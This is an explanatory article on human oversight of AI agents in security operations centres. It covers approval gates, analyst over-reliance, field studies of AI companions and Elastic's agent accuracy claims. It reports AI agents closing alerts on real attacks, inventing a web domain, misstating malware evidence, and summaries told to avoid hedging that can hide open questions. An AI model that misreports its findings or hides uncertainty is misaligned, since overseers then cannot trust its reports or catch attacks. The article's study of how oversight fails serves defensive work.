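When the model's decisions took effect in Canale's simulated company, 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks had no open alert left. This happened even though one attack could raise several alerts, so another alert might have stayed open after one was wrongly closed. The same decisions cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three.

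Analysts can't approve every alert closure in a large SOC. Elastic describes triaging tens of thousands of alerts a month. At 10 minutes each, 20,000 approvals would take about 3,300 hours, or a month's work for about 21 full-time analysts. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells investigation agents. The survey found that organisations already leave 55 per cent of their alerts uninvestigated, and that only 2 per cent of organisations fully investigate every alert. A SOC could require approval for closures that involve important systems or rely on searches that returned nothing, then review a sample of the rest.

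**Disabling a host or account.** The practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether this should require human approval. One analyst argued that acting late is riskier than acting by mistake, because an administrator can unlock an account the next day. Another considered automated action too risky, and a SOC manager warned that isolating a critical server or blocking a partner's domain would disrupt the business. They may have disagreed partly because they had different actions in mind.

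A simple calculation separates these cases. Let *p* be the probability that the host or account is compromised, *D* the damage an intruder would do while the team waits for approval, and *W* the cost of disabling it wrongly. If the reviewer eventually reaches the right answer, waiting costs *pD* on average, and acting at once costs (1 − *p*)*W*. Acting at once is therefore better when

*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*)

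Suppose *D* is 20. Locking j.ortega's account by mistake might do 1 unit of harm, so the team should lock it and ask for approval afterwards if the chance of compromise is above about 5 per cent. Wrongly isolating FILE-02, which the whole company uses, might do 30 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 60 per cent.

In the invented incident, if the creation of the scheduled task at 09:18:47 had triggered an alert, responders would have had about 12 minutes to isolate FIN-07 before someone used it to log on to FILE-02. The 212 MB left 13 minutes after that. A half-hour wait for approval would have been too long to prevent either. A team can avoid this delay by approving some actions in advance, such as isolating an ordinary desktop computer for one hour, after which a person must decide whether to continue the isolation.

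Wiping or restoring a machine is irreversible, so both should always require approval. Waiting for approval does little harm once the machine is off the network.

**Releasing the report.** The approver should read the final text, because a last edit can turn "FILE-02 sent 212 MB" back into "payroll files were stolen", and corrections seldom reach everyone who read the first version. But holding the report until every question is answered may break the law. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours to notify the authority of a personal data breach, and lets it supply details later. The company could report the transfer on time and state that it is still determining which files were involved.

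This approval requirement also establishes who is responsible for the text. In the interviews, a chief information security officer asked who would be responsible for a model's mistake: the analyst, the manager, the officer or the vendor. The officer added that customers would want accountability. A recorded approval at least identifies the person who accepted the claims.

Ordinary software has to enforce all these gates, because an agent with permission to disable accounts can do so even if its instructions require approval. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that could call only a fixed set of functions for reading data, so a bad run wasted an investigation but changed nothing on the network.

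### Why reviewers stop checking

Requiring human approval gives no protection if the reviewer approves everything. *Over-reliance* means accepting a system's output without the checking it needs. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026 and asked them to rate five risks of language models, including invented information and leaks of sensitive data. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews.

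Earlier research on SOCs mostly recorded complaints about false alarms. These practitioners were more worried about analysts missing attacks because they trusted a model. One chief information security officer said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most participants wanted models to err towards raising alarms, which a person could then dismiss. That would lower the risk of wrongly closing an alert but give the same reviewers more to read.

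Participants attributed over-reliance mainly to people and working conditions, including inexperience, tiredness, time pressure and a weaker sense of responsibility when a machine is involved in the decision. A SOC manager said that after a model works well for a while, people skip one review because it's easier, then skip more, until the model is making decisions even though nobody chose to let it. A few participants admitted they didn't always verify a model's output.

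Some participants believed that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, yet others considered models most useful to junior staff. A SOC that gives an agent's reports to its junior analysts may therefore be relying on the reviewers least able to catch mistakes.

The interviews recorded participants' opinions and did not measure error rates. The researchers themselves put over-reliance on the list, which may have made it more prominent, and people interested in language models were probably more likely to volunteer. Participants also recommended several safeguards that few of them had in place.

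Ndichu and colleagues describe similar shortcuts from before language models. Analysts who face a constant stream of poor alerts may suppress whole categories, skim by severity or rely too much on a tool's severity score. They could rely too much on an agent's verdict in the same way.

### How analysts checked a companion in a university SOC

Banstola and colleagues observed what analysts did with an AI agent's reports. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a large university's SOC for about 14 months and built the agent there. It searched logs, looked up addresses in outside databases and drafted a report on each alert. Six experienced analysts, not counting the researchers, used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026. Each ticket records one alert and its outcome.

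At first, the companion gave the results of its lookups as text, and the analysts hardly used it. One insisted on repeating each lookup by hand. The researchers then had the software open the web page behind each lookup and attach a screenshot, which the model could not have made up because it could only produce text. Analysts used the companion for 1.4 per cent of tickets in the first four weeks and 47.9 per cent in the last four. These figures don't isolate the effect of the screenshots, because other changes, including a new report layout, also contributed, and only three of the 108 tickets came before the screenshots. But analysts kept some or all of the screenshots in 95 of the 105 later tickets.

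The analysts treated the companion's evidence and its judgement differently:

| Part of the companion's draft | Tickets in which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 of 108 |
| The verdict | 72 of 108 |
| The recommended action | 74 of 108 |

Analysts often removed a recommendation and filed the rest of the draft almost unchanged. Many of their corrections drew on local knowledge. Of the 40 alerts the companion marked as uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless, and 15 of those involved the same kind of network tunnel, which students at this university commonly set up.

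These changes show that the analysts did more than approve the drafts, but not that the analysts were right. The companion and the analyst reached opposite verdicts in seven tickets, and in all seven the companion called the alert malicious and the analyst called it harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider one of the seven a clear error by the companion and the other six matters of judgement. In 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the companion's statement of uncertainty, so later readers could not tell that the evidence had left a question open.

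The clear error also shows the limits of a screenshot. An alert linked to a page about known malware as background for the detection rule. The companion reported the malware as if it had been on the computer and looked it up in an outside database. The database entry was real, but nothing connected the malware to that computer. A reviewer who checked only that the page was real would have accepted the claim.

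In another ticket, the companion named a suspicious web domain that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. It had the same form as the domains in the alert, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst caught the error by asking where the domain came from. Analysts asked for evidence like this in only six of the 108 tickets, but they could also read the tool results directly, and they added their own screenshots to 51 reports.

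There is limited evidence for Banstola and colleagues' argument that their observations ease the concern about over-reliance. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the number of undetected errors is unknown. The users were experienced, had volunteered and knew that the system was experimental. The three who used it most closed tickets in a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, including the Companion's run time, so some checks must have been short. Near the end of the study, one of the three told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

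### Checking tools in a company SOC

*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar six-month project at a multinational company. Two researchers worked with the company's SOC to build tools that wrote log queries, drafted explanations of what caused an incident, and found computers that had stopped reporting to the security system.

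Analysts there treated the output as a hypothesis. They asked whether they could quickly compare it with something they knew, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether checking it took more time than the tool saved. The first query tool failed these tests. It had no suitable way to accept the details of an alert, so it filled its queries with generic or invented values. People used the tool more after the researchers added a separate box for log data and, later, examples from the analysts' own work.

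The study helps explain how analysts decide whether to trust a tool, but it doesn't count the errors they caught. One enthusiastic user, a new recruit, began investigations with the tool's account of the cause. That may well be a good way to learn, but it means the recruit read the model's explanation before forming their own.

### Whether sources and explanations help

Several practitioners interviewed wanted models to give reasons and sources so they could check the output. Others doubted this would help. One analyst noted that citations are not always reliable, and a security engineer warned that a model can argue persuasively when it is wrong.

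*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (February 2025), a controlled experiment, partly supports both sides. The researchers varied whether a model's answer was correct and whether it came with sources or an explanation. Participants agreed with wrong answers less often when those answers had sources, but they still agreed 68.2 per cent of the time. They answered these questions most accurately when they saw sources without an explanation. When they saw an explanation, they were more accurate if it contradicted itself. The researchers suggest that some participants noticed a conflict between the answer and its sources and spent longer resolving it.

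The participants were not reviewing intrusion reports, so the percentages may not apply to that task. The result still suggests an easy change to try, which is to show the reviewer each claim beside its log records and hide the agent's reasoning until the reviewer has recorded a verdict.

Evidence from security work is thinner. Hahn and colleagues cite a study in which analysts seldom opened a deployed AI explanation tool, and the tool did not improve their accuracy. They also cite an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by a model alone often omitted critical details or contained errors. Neither result shows whether citations help a SOC analyst reject a false claim. Thurner and colleagues propose an experiment to test this, in which junior and senior analysts would work under time pressure and see different combinations of reasoning, sources and confidence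 levels.

### Elastic's 92 per cent and the one-click closure

Elastic reports that the share of correct verdicts from the agents in its own SOC rose from 60 to 92 per cent without a change of model. The company attributes the gain to better background information. The agents now receive instructions written for each detection rule, details about the user, and the reasons analysts gave for closing cases under the same rule in the past 30 days.

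The company is reporting on its own product, and it counts an agent's verdict as "correct" when it matches the reason the analyst chose when closing the case. While the figure was 60 per cent, analysts had stopped reading the agents' summaries, so their decisions were largely independent of the agents' verdicts. Once the summaries improved, analysts began to read them before closing cases, so some of the increase could come from analysts following the agents.

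The past closures may also raise agreement without improving detection. In Elastic's example of a rule with 48 false alarms in 50 alerts, an agent could agree with the analysts 96 per cent of the time by always answering "false alarm". The agents are instructed to treat analysts' past decisions as the truth, so if an analyst wrongly closed an alert about a real attack, the agents could close the next one for that reason. Elastic doesn't publish the number of missed attacks, which would help show whether this happens.

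After these changes, Elastic added a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct" to the messages its analysts receive. One click, even from a phone, assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes, and tags and closes the case. The agent's summary links to the queries the agent ran, so the analyst can check them before clicking. But the agent's instructions call for opening lines that suit an analyst with five seconds to spare and contain "no hedging". Such a summary could easily omit that a conclusion rests on a search that returned no results.

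The click records who closed the case and when, but not whether they opened a log record. The closure notes don't show this either, because the software wrote them. If the 92 per cent includes cases closed this way, each counts as a correct verdict however little the analyst checked.

A SOC can keep the button and collect better evidence. The software can log which records the analyst opened and ask for one sentence in the analyst's own words. A second analyst can reinvestigate some closed cases without seeing the first verdict. This second review gives a fairer estimate of how often the agent and an independent person agree, but it will seldom find a missed attack. If 20,000 closed alerts include two real attacks, a random sample of 500 misses both about 95 per cent of the time.

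Planted cases can test analysts just as planted errors test a model reviewer. For example, a planted case could be a past attack with new names and dates and a convincing but false explanation that makes it seem harmless. The cases have to look ordinary, and someone has to be ready to stop any response they trigger. Planting them throughout a shift would also show whether checking gets worse as analysts tire. Ndichu and colleagues express that decline as an analyst's accuracy at the start of the shift minus their accuracy later on.
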